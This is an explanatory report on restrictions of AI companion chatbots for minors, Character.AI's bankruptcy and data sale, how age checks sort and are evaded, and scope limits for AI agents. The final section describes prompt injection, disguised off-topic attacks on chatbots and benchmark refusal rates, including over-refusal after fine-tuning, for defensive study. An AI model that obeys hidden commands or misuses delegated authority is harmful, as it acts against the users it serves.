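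Replika's compromise spares people who are already attached and prevents new attachments of the same kind, which is a reasonable way to restrict adults. With minors, it would leave the most attached children using the product that caused the concern, in some cases for another five years.

The distress on Reddit doesn't show whether erotic role-play was good or bad for users. They may have lost companions that were good for them, or they may have become dependent and felt worse for a few weeks before improving. Only data from months later could show which happened, and the study doesn't include any.

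### Character.AI ends chat for minors

Character.AI gave its users more warning. It announced the change on 29 October 2025, limited minors to two hours of chat a day, lowered that limit over the following weeks and ended their open-ended chat by 25 November. It offered them Stories and tools for making videos with characters instead. The company said a tenth of its 20 million users were minors, which would mean about 2 million people lost access to open-ended chat.

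Stories could replace only part of what people had come for. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,468 descriptions of Character.AI characters and about 2,000 Reddit posts, all from before the ban. It found that people mainly used the service for intimate role-play, often with a character who had power over them, such as a boss, and for exploring fantasy worlds with no fixed limits. This contradicts the common view that they went there for companionship. A guided story can provide the fantasy world, though with less freedom. The intimate role-play is what designers of a safety measure would most want to remove from a child's account. The users' ages were unknown, so teenagers may have wanted something different.

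Namvarpour and colleagues' study of Reddit posts includes some reactions to age restrictions. Some people wanted companies to keep sexual material from younger users but objected to losing comfort and creative writing as well. One had used an app to manage their mental health and could no longer do so because they were a minor. Another left a platform after it asked them to verify their face. The researchers paraphrased these comments to protect the writers. They did not count how many teenagers had lost a way of coping, and not all the comments concern Character.AI.

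The study also contains accounts of grief. In the clearest one, which did not involve age limits, a user felt that a character had died after a model update changed its personality. Another user had a panic attack on waking to find a site unavailable. These accounts show how attached some users were, but they provide little evidence about whether ending chat for minors was a mistake, since an ordinary upgrade or a server failure caused similar distress.

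Character.AI has published no figures on what happened to its young users after they lost free-form chat. Nobody outside the company knows how many took up Stories, how many left, or whether they slept more, saw more of their friends or felt worse.

### Comparing many such changes

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) is the best available comparison across services. It lists 30 occasions between February 2023 and May 2026 when a company changed or ended a companion that people were using, including Replika's change and Character.AI's limits on minors. Safety or regulation was a reason for half of these. Most of the others had commercial causes, such as a company running out of money, so people would often lose companions even if no government or company restricted them for safety.

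For 19 of these changes, the researchers had enough data to analyse posts and comments on the services' Reddit forums, about 7 million in total. Their method has three steps:

1. Classifiers estimate what share of each day's posts contains signs of anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness or suicidal thinking.
2. A statistical model learns the trend from the 90 days before the change. It also uses three unrelated forums, on films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa, to account for events that affect everybody.
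3. The model estimates how far the forum jumped away from that trend on the day of the change, and whether the gap grew or shrank over the next two weeks.

On average, the odds that a post showed signs of anxiety rose by 10%, and the odds for suicidal thinking rose by 11.5%. If 2% of posts had shown suicidal thinking before, about 2.2% would have afterwards. The estimate for suicidal thinking is uncertain, and plausible values range from a 1% fall to a 25% rise.

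When a company removed or heavily restricted a feature that sustained users' relationship with the chatbot, the jump in the odds of suicidal language was 46% larger than when it left those features alone. All five changes that narrowed what users could say or role-play counted as breaking the relationship, even though users could still log in and talk. A company may therefore underestimate how severe a romance ban seems to a user who came for romance.

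These results have several weaknesses as evidence about Character.AI. The researchers gave no separate estimate for it, and its forum mixes adults with teenagers. They included a change only if there was evidence that users had reacted badly or if a companion had disappeared altogether, so the sample leaves out changes that people accepted quietly. The classifiers detect language and cannot diagnose anyone. Do and colleagues found no reliable sign that changes affecting children or other vulnerable groups had worse effects, but only nine of the 30 changes affected such groups, too few to rule out a difference.

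The results also seem to conflict with Zhao and colleagues' experiment, in which people who gave up AI assistants for two weeks became slightly less lonely. The difference is probably due to who was studied. Zhao's participants had volunteered and were mostly not using AI for company, whereas people posting on a companion forum had not been consulted and had often lost something they loved.

### Should a service stop suddenly or gradually?

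Warning people seems to help, although the evidence is mixed. Do and colleagues describe an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people felt less loss when they knew in advance that an immersive conversation with an AI would end. The benefit was greatest for those most attached. On the Reddit forums, a company's poor explanation of a change made no reliable difference to the first reaction, but signs of depression then grew by about 1.4% a day relative to other changes.

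Practical help appears to matter more. It includes letting users export their chats, keep an old version for a while or have a last conversation. Only eight of the 30 changes came with any. Without it, the initial jump in the odds of lonely language was 49% larger. That gap then shrank by nearly 4% a day, so on the model's figures it would have closed in about ten days. The help may have spared users some loneliness during those days, or it may have been a sign of a more careful company that handled the rest of the change better.

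By this standard, Character.AI's withdrawal was better than most, with 27 days' notice and a falling time limit. But because the limit was the same for everyone, it was abrupt for heavy users. Someone who chatted for five hours a day would lose three of them on the first day, while someone who chatted for 40 minutes would be unaffected until the limit fell below that. A limit based on each person's own use would be gentler. Cutting the five-hour user's time by a quarter each week would leave them 3 hours 45 minutes a day in the first week and about an hour and a half in the fourth.

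*"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), which studied discussions in five Reddit communities, reports that no major platform had deliberately designed a way for these relationships to end. It recommends giving users a clear ending and steering them towards other people. A forum summary of its proposals, *What Happens When an AI Companion “Dies”?*, adds gradual "sunset modes" and readable chat exports. Nobody has tested these designs on teenagers. A farewell scene could help a 14-year-old accept the end, or it could be their most upsetting conversation with the chatbot, so a company should try it on a small scale first, with people available to help.

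A company also has a reason to withdraw chat quickly, because each week of notice keeps users on a product it thinks is unsafe. If, for illustration, such a chatbot caused a severe crisis in one in 10,000 young users each year, 2 million minors would have 200 crises a year, or about 15 in 27 days. Stopping at once would prevent those 15, but the shock might cause others. Notice would be safer if it prevented more than 15 crises that a sudden stop would cause, or about one for every 130,000 people who lost access. No study of Reddit posts could detect an effect that small, so the choice still depends on judgement.

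### Where do users go?

Several studies describe people who lost one chatbot and moved to another, but none shows how common this is. According to Do and colleagues, Banks studied 58 users of Soulmate, a companion app that closed with about a week's notice. Many described the loss as a kind of death, and some tried to recreate the companion elsewhere. In the posts that Namvarpour and colleagues studied, one user copied old conversations into another account to continue with the same characters. Another used an AI coding tool to build a replacement for the platform because they found waiting for access to return unbearable.

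Some people run a companion on their own computer. *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026), a study of companions lost under China's new rules, reviews earlier work on users who moved their companions to other platforms or to local models. Local use may be the worst outcome for a safety measure, because no company can then enforce a time limit, check the user's age or respond to a crisis. But it takes some skill and effort, and users doubted that the copy was the same companion. That doubt could discourage the most attached users, who care most about the particular character.

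Users moving to other chatbots can cancel the benefit of a restriction, depending on how many move and how risky the new chatbots are. If people who stop using chatbots face no further risk from them, the new total harm, as a fraction of the old, is the share of users who move multiplied by the ratio of the new chatbot's risk to the old one's. Total harm therefore stays the same if half the users move to a chatbot that is twice as dangerous, and falls by 75% if all of them move to one with a quarter of the risk.

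The second example is plausible, because companion apps did about four times worse than general-purpose assistants in the test of health crises that Virginia's technology commission described. A teenager who moved from Character.AI to ChatGPT might therefore be safer, even if they talked just as much, while one who moved to a small app with no moderation would probably be in more danger. The formula leaves out any comfort that the old chatbot gave. Nobody has published *m* or *k* for Character.AI, but a survey of its former users could estimate *m* quite cheaply.

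### The bankruptcy and the attorneys general

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, less than a year after it withdrew chat from minors. The restriction may have made the company's bad position slightly worse, but the evidence doesn't show that it caused the bankruptcy. Computing costs had long exceeded revenue, and in its statement, *An Update on Character.ai*, the company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Minors were only about a tenth of its users, and probably a smaller share of its paying customers. Without revenue figures by age, nobody outside the company can say how much difference the restriction made.

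Two days after the filing, 40 attorneys general sent the bankruptcy court their notice, partly because they worried that a buyer could drop the limit on minors' chat. Their public statements put at least as much weight on privacy. In the Oregon justice department's announcement (Nguyen, 2026), Attorney General Dan Rayfield said the states wanted to stop the bankruptcy process from selling "highly personal information to the highest bidder". *AG Campbell Seeks Consumer Protections In Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, also mentions the company's store of private conversations about mental health and relationships. It adds that several states began investigating Character.AI after a 2024 lawsuit over a child's death.

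Even if a buyer keeps the limit, it has gaps. It applies only to users the service correctly identifies as minors, and Blake and colleagues report anecdotal signs that young people still get access, such as the characters and funny conversations they share on TikTok. Minors can also still use Stories, which need a content filter because an AI model writes them.

Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, reported that the 48-page draft contract for bidders contained none of the nine conditions the states had set. The court could still impose them in its order approving a sale. Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reported that 42 attorneys general moved to block the sale in November.

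Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC won the bankruptcy auction for Character.ai's brand, apps and AI models with an offer worth more than $32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reported that $24.7 million of the offer was in cash and that the deal includes 21 million user accounts. Disney won a licence to some of the company's intellectual property, along with certain legal claims, for $20 million.

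The winning bidder had existed for less than three weeks. Dupré reported that Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret until a judge insisted on disclosure, then named Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. Character.AI, the seller, says the new owner is committed to upholding its safety standards, but that statement is not binding. In early December, the states were still objecting to the sale, and the court had not yet held its hearing on it.

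The new state laws would not force the new owner to keep the full restriction everywhere. California's law will let services offer companion chatbots to minors, subject to time limits and other rules. New York's ban on chatbots posing as fictional humans will be a bigger obstacle, because such characters are Character.AI's main product.

### What a useful evaluation would need

Character.AI's withdrawal was a missed opportunity to learn whether this kind of limit works. Within four weeks, the company capped daily chat, ended it, introduced new formats and changed its age checks. The effects of these changes would be hard to separate even with perfect data. The final deadline also fell two days before Thanksgiving, when many American teenagers have time off school and see more of their families, so an improvement in their mood that week would have been weak evidence that the restriction helped.

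The most obvious measure, the number of messages in which minors mention suicide, would be misleading. It will fall almost to zero after a service ends chat because teenagers can no longer write such messages there, whether or not they feel any better. To find out how they are, somebody has to ask them, their parents or their doctors.

A company that wanted a fair comparison could withdraw chat from randomly chosen groups a few weeks apart, using the groups still waiting as controls for those that had already lost access. Character.AI gave everyone nearly four weeks' notice, so randomising the order within those weeks would have had very little downside, although some people would object to leaving any child on an unsafe product for longer than necessary.

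The age limit also allows a comparison that doesn't require delaying the change for anyone. In late February 2026, the company could have surveyed users who had turned 18 just before the November deadline and users who were about to turn 18. The two groups would have differed in age by only about three months, but the younger one would have spent that time without chat. If Character.AI's 2 million minors were spread evenly between 13 and 17, about 33,000 were born in any one month. About 1,600 responses from each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, roughly the size of the change in loneliness that Zhao and colleagues found. The results would apply to 17-year-olds but might not hold for 13-year-olds.

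Any service that withdraws open-ended chat should publish, without identifying anyone:

- how many accounts lost access at each age, and how the service decided who was a minor
- how long those users had been chatting each day, including the share above any time limit
- how many took up the replacement, and how many were still using it three and six months later
- the results of a survey of a random sample, before the change and at least six months after it, covering sleep, mood, loneliness, time with friends and use of other chatbots
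- complaints and requests for help that mentioned the change, especially those involving self-harm.

The daily-use figures would show how much time the limit freed for each person, and the survey would show how they spent it. An independent group should carry out the survey, because a company has reason to prefer favorable results.

Character.AI could still produce the first three items from its records, but the sale may make that harder. The attorneys general want to protect the sensitive data in the chat logs and account histories, and the surest way to do that would be to delete them. The court could ask for the counts first, because a table of ages and hours would not reveal what any child said.

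## How accurately age checks sort users, and how users evade them

A limit on minors' conversations protects only the minors the service identifies. An age check can mistake a minor for an adult or an adult for a minor, and a stricter check reduces the first error but increases the second. Minors can also get around an accurate check, for instance by borrowing an adult's account. Rescorla, Arnao and Cooper (2026) concluded in *Age Assurance Online* that no existing method is both accurate enough and widely available enough for a service to use alone.

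### How the methods work

The simplest method is self-declaration, in which the user types a date of birth and the service accepts it without checking. It costs almost nothing but fails whenever a user lies. It becomes less reliable once a service limits what minors can do, because teenagers who answer honestly then lose access.

Behavioural prediction uses a model to estimate from an account's history whether the user is a minor or an adult. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals ChatGPT uses, including how long the account has existed, when the user is active and what age they stated. A later help page, OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics the user talks about. An adult wrongly placed in the teen version can appeal by giving a live selfie or a government document to Persona, an outside identity-checking company. Neither source gives an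 error rate.

Age prediction based on behaviour is likely to misjudge adults with teenage habits and teenagers with adult ones. A teacher who asks about algebra every evening could look like a pupil. Rescorla and colleagues consider behaviour a poor primary check because a new account has no history. OpenAI stops running predictions on an account once its holder has verified their age. This spares adults repeated mistakes, but the prediction system can't then detect a child who later takes over the account.

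Developers train facial age estimation software on photographs of people whose ages are known. The software estimates a new person's age in years from their face, and the service compares the estimate with a threshold. Nearly anyone with a camera can use this method, but 17-year-olds and 18-year-olds often look alike.

For a document check, the user photographs a passport or driving licence. The software reads the date of birth and may compare the photo with a selfie, which makes it harder for a child to use a parent's card. The check is accurate for people who have a document, but many minors have none, so it works much better for proving that someone is over 18 than that they are over 16.

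A phone or app store can also store the user's age and share with each app only whether the user falls within a certain range, so the app never receives a face image or an identity document. This method fails when a family shares a tablet or a child gets hold of an unrestricted device, and it is hard to enforce on desktop computers, where people can install almost any software.

Services often combine these methods. Character.AI's check, introduced in late 2025, first analyzed login information, activity on the platform and signals from other companies. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that users judged to be adults at this stage had nothing more to do. Others could take a selfie, and only those who failed that step had to show a document to Persona.

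### How far off face estimates are

The best public measurements of how accurately software estimates age from photographs come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. NIST runs software submitted by developers on large collections of photographs and reports the mean absolute error, which is the average number of years by which the estimates are off. According to NIST, the most accurate software in 2014 had an error of 4.3 years. A decade later, software from the company Idemia had an error of about 2.75 years on border-crossing photographs (Biometric Update's *Age estimation leaders emerge in NIST evaluation*). That figure is an average across both sexes and 13 ages, so the error for a specific group, such as 17-year-old girls, could be much larger.

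Errors are somewhat smaller for young people. For ages 18 to 24, software from the company ROC had an error of 2.3 years on police mugshots (Biometric Update's *ROC set new highs in NIST biometrics testing for age estimation*). For ages 13 to 16, software from the company Yoti had an error of 1.88 years (Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans*). Yoti's software correctly placed 57% of 13- to 16-year-olds in that age band, and wrongly placed 8.3% of children aged 8 to 12 in it. A service for 13- to 16-year-olds that relied on it alone would turn away 43% of them. ROC (2026) announced in March 2026 that it led the ranking for ages 13 to 16, so the lowest error for that group is probably now slightly smaller.

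Australia's government commissioned a separate trial before its ban on social media accounts for under-16s. The government says the trial covered more than 60 technologies from 48 vendors. It found a "grey zone" of two to three years on either side of an age limit, in which estimates are unreliable. The trade publication Biometric Update concluded that a service that wants to admit only over-18s should probably set its threshold at 21. Under a similar rule called Challenge 25, British shops ask anyone who looks under 25 to prove they are old enough to buy alcohol.

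Particle.news' *Australia's Age-Check Report Backs Under-16 Social Media Ban* reports that about 8.5% of 16-year-olds in the trial's tests failed a check they should have passed. This rate alone doesn't show how accurate the check was, because a lenient check rejects few people of any age near the limit. Comparing it with NIST's results for similar ages, which appear far worse, would also require the share of 15-year-olds who got through.

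The evidence on sex and ethnicity is less precise. The Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Part D*, the volume on estimation, describes many systems as broadly fair but reports that some were less accurate near age limits for female-presenting and non-Caucasian users. The trial's final report found no significant disparity in error rates across skin tones. According to Biometric Update's *Age assurance trial's statement on bias called into question in data analysis*, the *Guardian* then analysed the trial's data and found that the software was less accurate for people of Indigenous or south-east Asian background. Both findings could be right, because people of different ethnic backgrounds can have the same skin tone, and comparing users by skin tone alone would miss differences between them.

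The Free Speech Union of Australia, a campaign group that opposes the rules, objects that the trial had only one peer reviewer, whom the trial's own team appointed. That is a fair reason to be cautious about the report's favourable conclusions, but it gives less reason to doubt the grey zone, because that finding is unfavourable to the technology.

### Sorting a million users

Even a fairly accurate check can wrongly flag many adults as minors, because most services have far more adults than minors. Suppose a service has 1,000,000 users, 10% of them minors, and its check flags 90% of the minors and 5% of the adults. It would flag 90,000 minors and miss 10,000. It would also flag 45,000 adults, who would make up a third of everyone flagged.

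Those rates are invented, but ROC's measured error gives a rough idea of how accurately a face check might sort users. Assume that estimates follow a bell curve around a person's true age. An average error of 2.3 years then corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.9 years (2.3 × √(π/2)). Assume also that the service's minors are evenly distributed between 13 and 17 and its adults between 18 and 35, as they might be on an app popular with young people.

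| Check | Minors found | Minors missed | Adults flagged | Adults as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented rates | 90,000 | 10,000 | 45,000 | 33% |
| Face estimate, threshold of 18 | 78,000 | 22,000 | 57,000 | 42% |
| Face estimate, threshold of 21 | 96,000 | 4,000 | 161,000 | 63% |

With a threshold of 18, the software passes about 43% of 17-year-olds as adults but only 6% of 13-year-olds. The youngest users, who may be at most risk, are the easiest to detect. Raising the threshold to 21 cuts the number of missed minors by about four fifths and nearly triples the number of adults flagged. For each extra minor found, the service flags about six more adults. Selfies taken in a dim bedroom would probably give less accurate age estimates than mugshots, and estimates for some groups might be too high or too low on average.

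A service can spare adults some of this by using several methods in sequence, as Persona's *Verifying Age* recommends. Suppose the invented check is behavioural, and only the people it flags take a selfie, which clears anyone estimated to be at least 21. The selfie clears about 37,000 of the 45,000 flagged adults and leaves 8,000 who need a document. It also clears nearly 4,000 minors, so the number of minors missed rises from 10,000 to about 14,000. In practice, more than 8,000 adults would need a document, because adults who behave like teenagers are probably younger than average.

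Offering several methods also gives a determined minor several attempts. If three methods each wrongly passed 10% of minors and their mistakes were independent, about 27% of minors who tried all three would pass at least one.

Age limits below 18 are even harder to enforce. California's law will have somewhat looser rules for 16- and 17-year-olds, so a service may want to distinguish them from younger children. With Yoti's error of 1.88 years and the same assumptions, the software would classify about 42% of 15-year-olds as over 16. Few of them would have a document that could prove their age.

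### The adults in Character.AI's records

Character.AI's records for March 2025 include 21.6 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them with a declared age under 18. The company doesn't need software to find those users, but it also needs to find the minors among the other 19.5 million accounts. Nobody outside the company knows how many of those accounts belong to minors.

If one in ten of those accounts belongs to a minor, the check with the invented rates would find about 1.8 million of them and flag 880,000 adult accounts. A third of the flagged accounts would again belong to adults. If only one in 50 does, the check would find 350,000 minors' accounts and flag 960,000 adult ones, or 73% of the total. The same check is therefore much harder to justify if most children told the truth. (These are accounts rather than people, and many may be duplicates or abandoned.)

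In an October 2026 notice to the bankruptcy court, state attorneys general concluded that the company had probably misclassified a significant amount of minors' data as adults' data, Bot Mutiny reported.

Critics also claim that the checks introduced in late 2025 left a large gap. ParentsTogether's *Character AI just became the first major AI chatbot platform* states that the company verified existing children's accounts but not new accounts that declared an adult age. The Kentucky attorney general's January 2026 complaint, *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies, Inc*, similarly alleges that children could still reach open-ended chat by giving a false birthdate. ParentsTogether campaigns on the issue and Kentucky is suing the company, so neither is neutral. But the claim fits how the check worked, since it analyzed past activity, which can reveal little about a new account.

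The checks also reached users slowly. According to PiunikaWeb, users in Brazil, Canada and New Zealand said in November 2025 that they had seen no age check, and even some American adults never saw one.

There is little sign that the gap closed in 2026. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* describes new safety measures, none of them an age check: help for users who mention self-harm, closer monitoring of conversations and a way to block other users. In October, the states still wanted any buyer to use age assurance that does not rely only on declared birthdates. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) repeated their concern that users could circumvent the limits on minors. None of these statements gives the number of minors who got through.

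### How users get past a limit

The most obvious way to evade an age check is to give a false age, which works wherever a service relies on users to state their own age. Parental tools can be just as easy to evade. According to Kentucky's complaint, a child could stop Character.AI's weekly reports to parents by changing an account setting.

Users can get past better checks by borrowing an adult's account or documents, sometimes with the adult's help. Rescorla and colleagues cite Australian government research in which 34% of parents and carers were willing to help a child evade the under-16 rule. The research was done for a publicity campaign about the rule and measured intentions rather than behaviour. Parents may also feel differently about a companion chatbot than about Instagram, where their child's friends are. But if a third of parents would help, many children could get past a system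 that relies on parents to confirm their age. California's law partly avoids this problem by letting parents relax some limits openly.

A virtual private network (VPN) can make a user appear to be in a country that requires no age check. Interest in VPNs has risen sharply in places that introduced checks, according to Rescorla and colleagues, but nobody can tell from these figures how many children evade the checks. Adults also use VPNs to avoid showing identification. In a British poll about the Online Safety Act's age checks, fewer than 15% of adults said they would be likely to provide any proof of age to visit a pornography site. The pornography company Aylo reported that its traffic from Louisiana fell by 80% when the state required age checks, which is far too much for minors alone to explain.

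The number of accounts that platforms remove is an equally poor measure of success. A child who loses an account under Australia's rule can open another with a false age, so many children may still use a service that has removed many accounts. It would be better to ask a random sample of children, in confidence, which services they used in the past week.

China's limits on how long minors can play online games are a closer precedent for a time cap on chat. Rescorla and colleagues cite a study that found no evidence that heavy gaming fell in one segment of the industry, and a report that children often used their parents' identities. China controls the internet more tightly than any country now considering limits on chatbots, so those countries should probably expect at least as much evasion.

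Some users instead try to fool the camera with a picture or synthetic video. Mobile apps can make this harder by checking that the images come from the phone's own camera, but websites cannot. Rescorla and colleagues mention that synthetic faces easily fooled a system used by Discord, the group-chat service.

Users can get past a limit on relationships or topics without evading the age check. They can recast a companion chat as fiction or as help with a task, or only imply a romance, as the Youth AI Safety Institute's testers did with ChatGPT. A conversation can also cross the limit by accident, such as when a chat about homework becomes personal. A perfect age check would not prevent either, though a time cap would still apply.

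How hard people try to evade an age check depends on what they would lose. Rescorla and colleagues distinguish services that give minors safer settings from services that block them. A teenager in ChatGPT for Teens can still get help with chemistry and may hardly notice the difference, while a teenager on Character.AI loses the main product. A stricter limit can therefore do less good than expected because more people evade it. If withdrawing chat removed all of the risk but half of the teenagers evaded the restriction, it would achieve no more than a milder limit that removed half of the risk and nobody evaded.

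### Privacy and wrongly excluded adults

Age checks require even users who are allowed on the service to disclose something sensitive. In most systems, the company that checks the age learns who the user is and which service they want to use. The service learns only the result, but nothing technical stops the two companies from combining their records. An adult might reasonably hesitate to link their face or passport to an app for romantic role-play.

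A few companies perform many of the age checks, so a breach at one could expose people who use many different services. Rescorla and colleagues cite a study of Texas and Georgia in which the five largest providers covered almost 75% of the market. They also warn that some providers may keep documents and fail to protect them, and give the verification company AU10TIX as an example.

Deleting documents soon after they are uploaded reduces this risk. Persona deletes the selfies and documents of ChatGPT users within seven days, according to OpenAI, and keeps those of Character.AI users for one week, according to PiunikaWeb (2025). If all 45,000 wrongly flagged adults in the example uploaded a document at some point during a year, a seven-day rule would leave only about 860 on file at any time. Users cannot confirm that their documents were deleted.

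Two designs avoid creating such a store. One checks age on the device itself. The other uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets a phone prove its owner is over 18 without revealing anything else about them. Even someone who broke into the service's computers would not learn who the user was. Neither is widely used.

For chatbot users, the conversations may be more sensitive than the documents. Character.AI's bankruptcy sale covers users' chats, IP addresses, location-related metadata and the risk scores the company gave to users it had flagged (Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*). A company's safety systems may analyse users' behaviour to protect people, but a later owner can use the resulting information for something else. Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*,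 reported the states' complaint that the buyer would not have to follow the existing privacy policy or honour requests to delete data.

The states argue that the sale would be unlawful, and point out that Character.AI told users in its policy that it did not sell personal information for money. But Bot Mutiny says the policy contained no promise to keep data out of a transfer like this one.

The states want the court, at a minimum, to exclude children's conversations from the sale, but poor age checks also make those conversations harder to identify. Character.AI could easily exclude chats from the 2.1 million accounts whose users declared an age under 18. But if a 14-year-old entered an adult's birthdate in 2023 and then confided in a chatbot therapist, the company's records would probably list those chats as an adult's.

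Whether the gain justifies these drawbacks depends on what wrongly flagged adults lose. In ChatGPT, they can keep using the teen version without proving their age. On Character.AI, they lose open-ended chat until they pass a check. If half of the 45,000 flagged adults in the example refuse the check or have no suitable document, 22,500 adults lose access so that the limit can cover 90,000 minors. At the earlier illustrative rate of one severe crisis a year per 10,000 young users, the limit would prevent at most nine such crises a year, though it might also prevent milder harms. Most people would accept that exchange if the adults lost only some entertainment, but it is harder to accept if many of them have nobody else to talk to.

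### Limits that need no age check

If a service applies the same limit to everyone, it doesn't need to sort users by age, so it doesn't need face scans or identity documents. A child also can't get around the limit by entering a false birthdate or using a parent's account.

The drawback of a universal limit is that it applies to every adult. In the example, it would cover all 100,000 minors and 900,000 adults, while the age-based limit would cover 90,000 minors and 45,000 adults. The universal limit would therefore restrict about 86 more adults for each extra minor it covers. It compares better if many minors evade the age check. If a third of the 90,000 do so, the age-based limit covers only 60,000 minors, and the universal limit restricts about 21 more adults for each extra minor.

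Even 86 may be acceptable if the limit does adults little harm or helps them. A rule against flattery is the best candidate, because Ibrahim and colleagues found in a three-week experiment that a flattering chatbot left adults less satisfied with their real social lives. Most people who confide in chatbots are also adults, so a universal rule would reach many users whom a rule for minors would not cover. A two-hour cap is a much worse candidate because it would interrupt a programmer during an ordinary working day, and anyone determined to keep talking could open a second account.

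A middle option is a default that any user can change without proving their age. For example, a companion app could start every account with memory off and a daily time limit, and let the user change both. These defaults would do little to stop a determined teenager, but they would protect a child who lied about their age at sign-up and never opened the settings. The service could then require proof of age only for the features it considers most dangerous to children, such as erotic role-play, so adults who didn't want those features would never have to show their face or a passport.

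## Whether limits on scope carry over to AI agents

An AI agent uses tools to take actions over many steps, so its scope can mean the subjects it may discuss or the things it may do. Limits on action cover which tools the agent can use, which data it can read, how much it can spend and how long it can run. A developer can limit what an agent discusses without limiting what it does. For example, a customer-service agent might discuss only parcels but still have permission to refund every order in the company's database.

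### Keeping a chatbot to its task

Developers usually keep a chatbot to a task through its hidden instructions, called the system prompt. For example, they might instruct a flight-booking chatbot to decline all other subjects. They can also add a classifier that blocks off-topic messages, or fine-tune the model, which means training it further on conversations in which a chatbot declines off-topic requests.

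A fixed dialogue flow is stricter than the other methods, which depend on a model's judgement about whether a message is on-topic. Ordinary software asks for the destination, then the date, then the number of passengers, and the language model does little more than turn "next Friday" into a date. If a user types a complaint about school into the date field, the software only asks for the date again.

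In *CantTalkAboutThis* (2024), Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA built an early test of that judgement. They had AI models write 1,080 conversations in nine fields, such as banking and travel, and insert messages that tried to draw the chatbot off topic. For example, a customer who has just booked a flight asks how to get a pilot's licence. GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading model, deflected 74% of such messages in one set written by AI, but about half of those written by two human experts. NVIDIA's own model deflected 10% of the experts' messages before fine-tuning and 75% or 95% afterwards, depending on which AI model had written the training conversations. The 95% version also wrongly turned away about 3% of on-topic messages.

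The experts' messages were probably harder because they changed the subject more gently. In one of the paper's examples, a traveller with a ticket to Miami asks about the best beaches nearby. Many airlines would be happy for a chatbot to answer that, so part of the difficulty is that the developer has to decide where the task ends.

In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) used system prompts to turn each tested model into 21 narrow chatbots, such as a bank helper and a medical scheduler. They asked these chatbots exam questions on unrelated subjects, both directly and after another AI model had disguised the questions as requests within the chatbot's scope. The table shows some of the English results. All the models are now well behind the best available.

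| Model | On-topic questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

Llama's refusal rate for disguised off-topic questions rose to 85% when each question was followed by a sentence telling the model to return to its system prompt, and it still answered almost as many on-topic questions. The same sentence made Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, refuse 43% of on-topic questions. After a Llama chatbot for human-resources questions had answered one disguised question, its refusal rate for plain off-topic questions fell from almost 100% to 53%.

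Even a 95.2% refusal rate gives limited protection against a persistent user, who would have about a 39% chance of getting past the refusals at least once in ten independent attempts. The test also used exam questions, so it is weak evidence of whether a homework tutor would let a conversation about algebra turn into one about a breakup.

Fine-tuning a model to avoid a subject can make it refuse many harmless requests. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) reports that training on harmful political prompts alone cut unsafe behaviour on broader tests from 26% to 0.1% in the strongest case, but wrongful refusals on a separate test rose from 2% to 74%. Adding pairs of similar harmful and harmless prompts to the training reduced wrongful refusals near the boundary from 33% to 4%, while correct refusals fell only from 92% to 88%.

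### Least privilege

Security engineers follow the principle of least privilege, giving each program only the authority its task requires. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies this principle to agents. A developer can control which tools the agent sees, whether it may use a tool at the current step, and the details of each request, such as the recipient or the amount. The developer can also limit how much data a tool returns to the model and how much authority the agent passes on when it delegates part of a job to another agent.

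These limits protect against trickery as well as mistakes. An agent reads both its instructions and its data as text, so it may obey a command hidden in a web page. This attack is called prompt injection. An agent that falls for it is what security researchers call a confused deputy, a program that misuses its authority on behalf of someone who has none. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) proposes treating every tool an agent can see as authority it already holds, and supplying risky tools only when a step requires them.

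*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) starts from the view that general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees. It proposes designs that prevent untrusted text from triggering any consequential action after the agent reads it. In one, called plan-then-execute, the agent fixes its list of steps before it opens any web page or email. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), a guide to this method, recommends giving the planning model no tools beyond the ability to list what is available. Each step then gets only the tools it needs, from among those the agent's role permits.

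This design makes the agent less flexible. Suppose a traveller tells an agent, "Read the email from my host and do whatever it says about getting there." A strict version of the design could summarise the email but not follow its directions, because the email is untrusted text. The request is reasonable, and a human assistant would carry it out without hesitation.

### A travel-booking agent

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), an earlier edition of the company's public description of how its models should behave, gives the example of a user who asks a model to arrange a business trip from San Francisco to London from 15 to 18 March. Before booking anything, the model proposes a scope: flights, a hotel near Canary Wharf and local transport, for at most $4,000 in total, with every reservation made within 24 hours.

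Suppose a travel-booking agent chooses a $9,000 business-class ticket by mistake. Confining its conversation to travel would not prevent this, because the purchase is itself about travel. A payment card with a $4,000 limit would decline the purchase, whether the cause was a misread price, a hidden command or a fault in the model. The limit must cover the whole trip, because with a $4,000 limit on each purchase the agent could still buy three tickets at $3,900 each.

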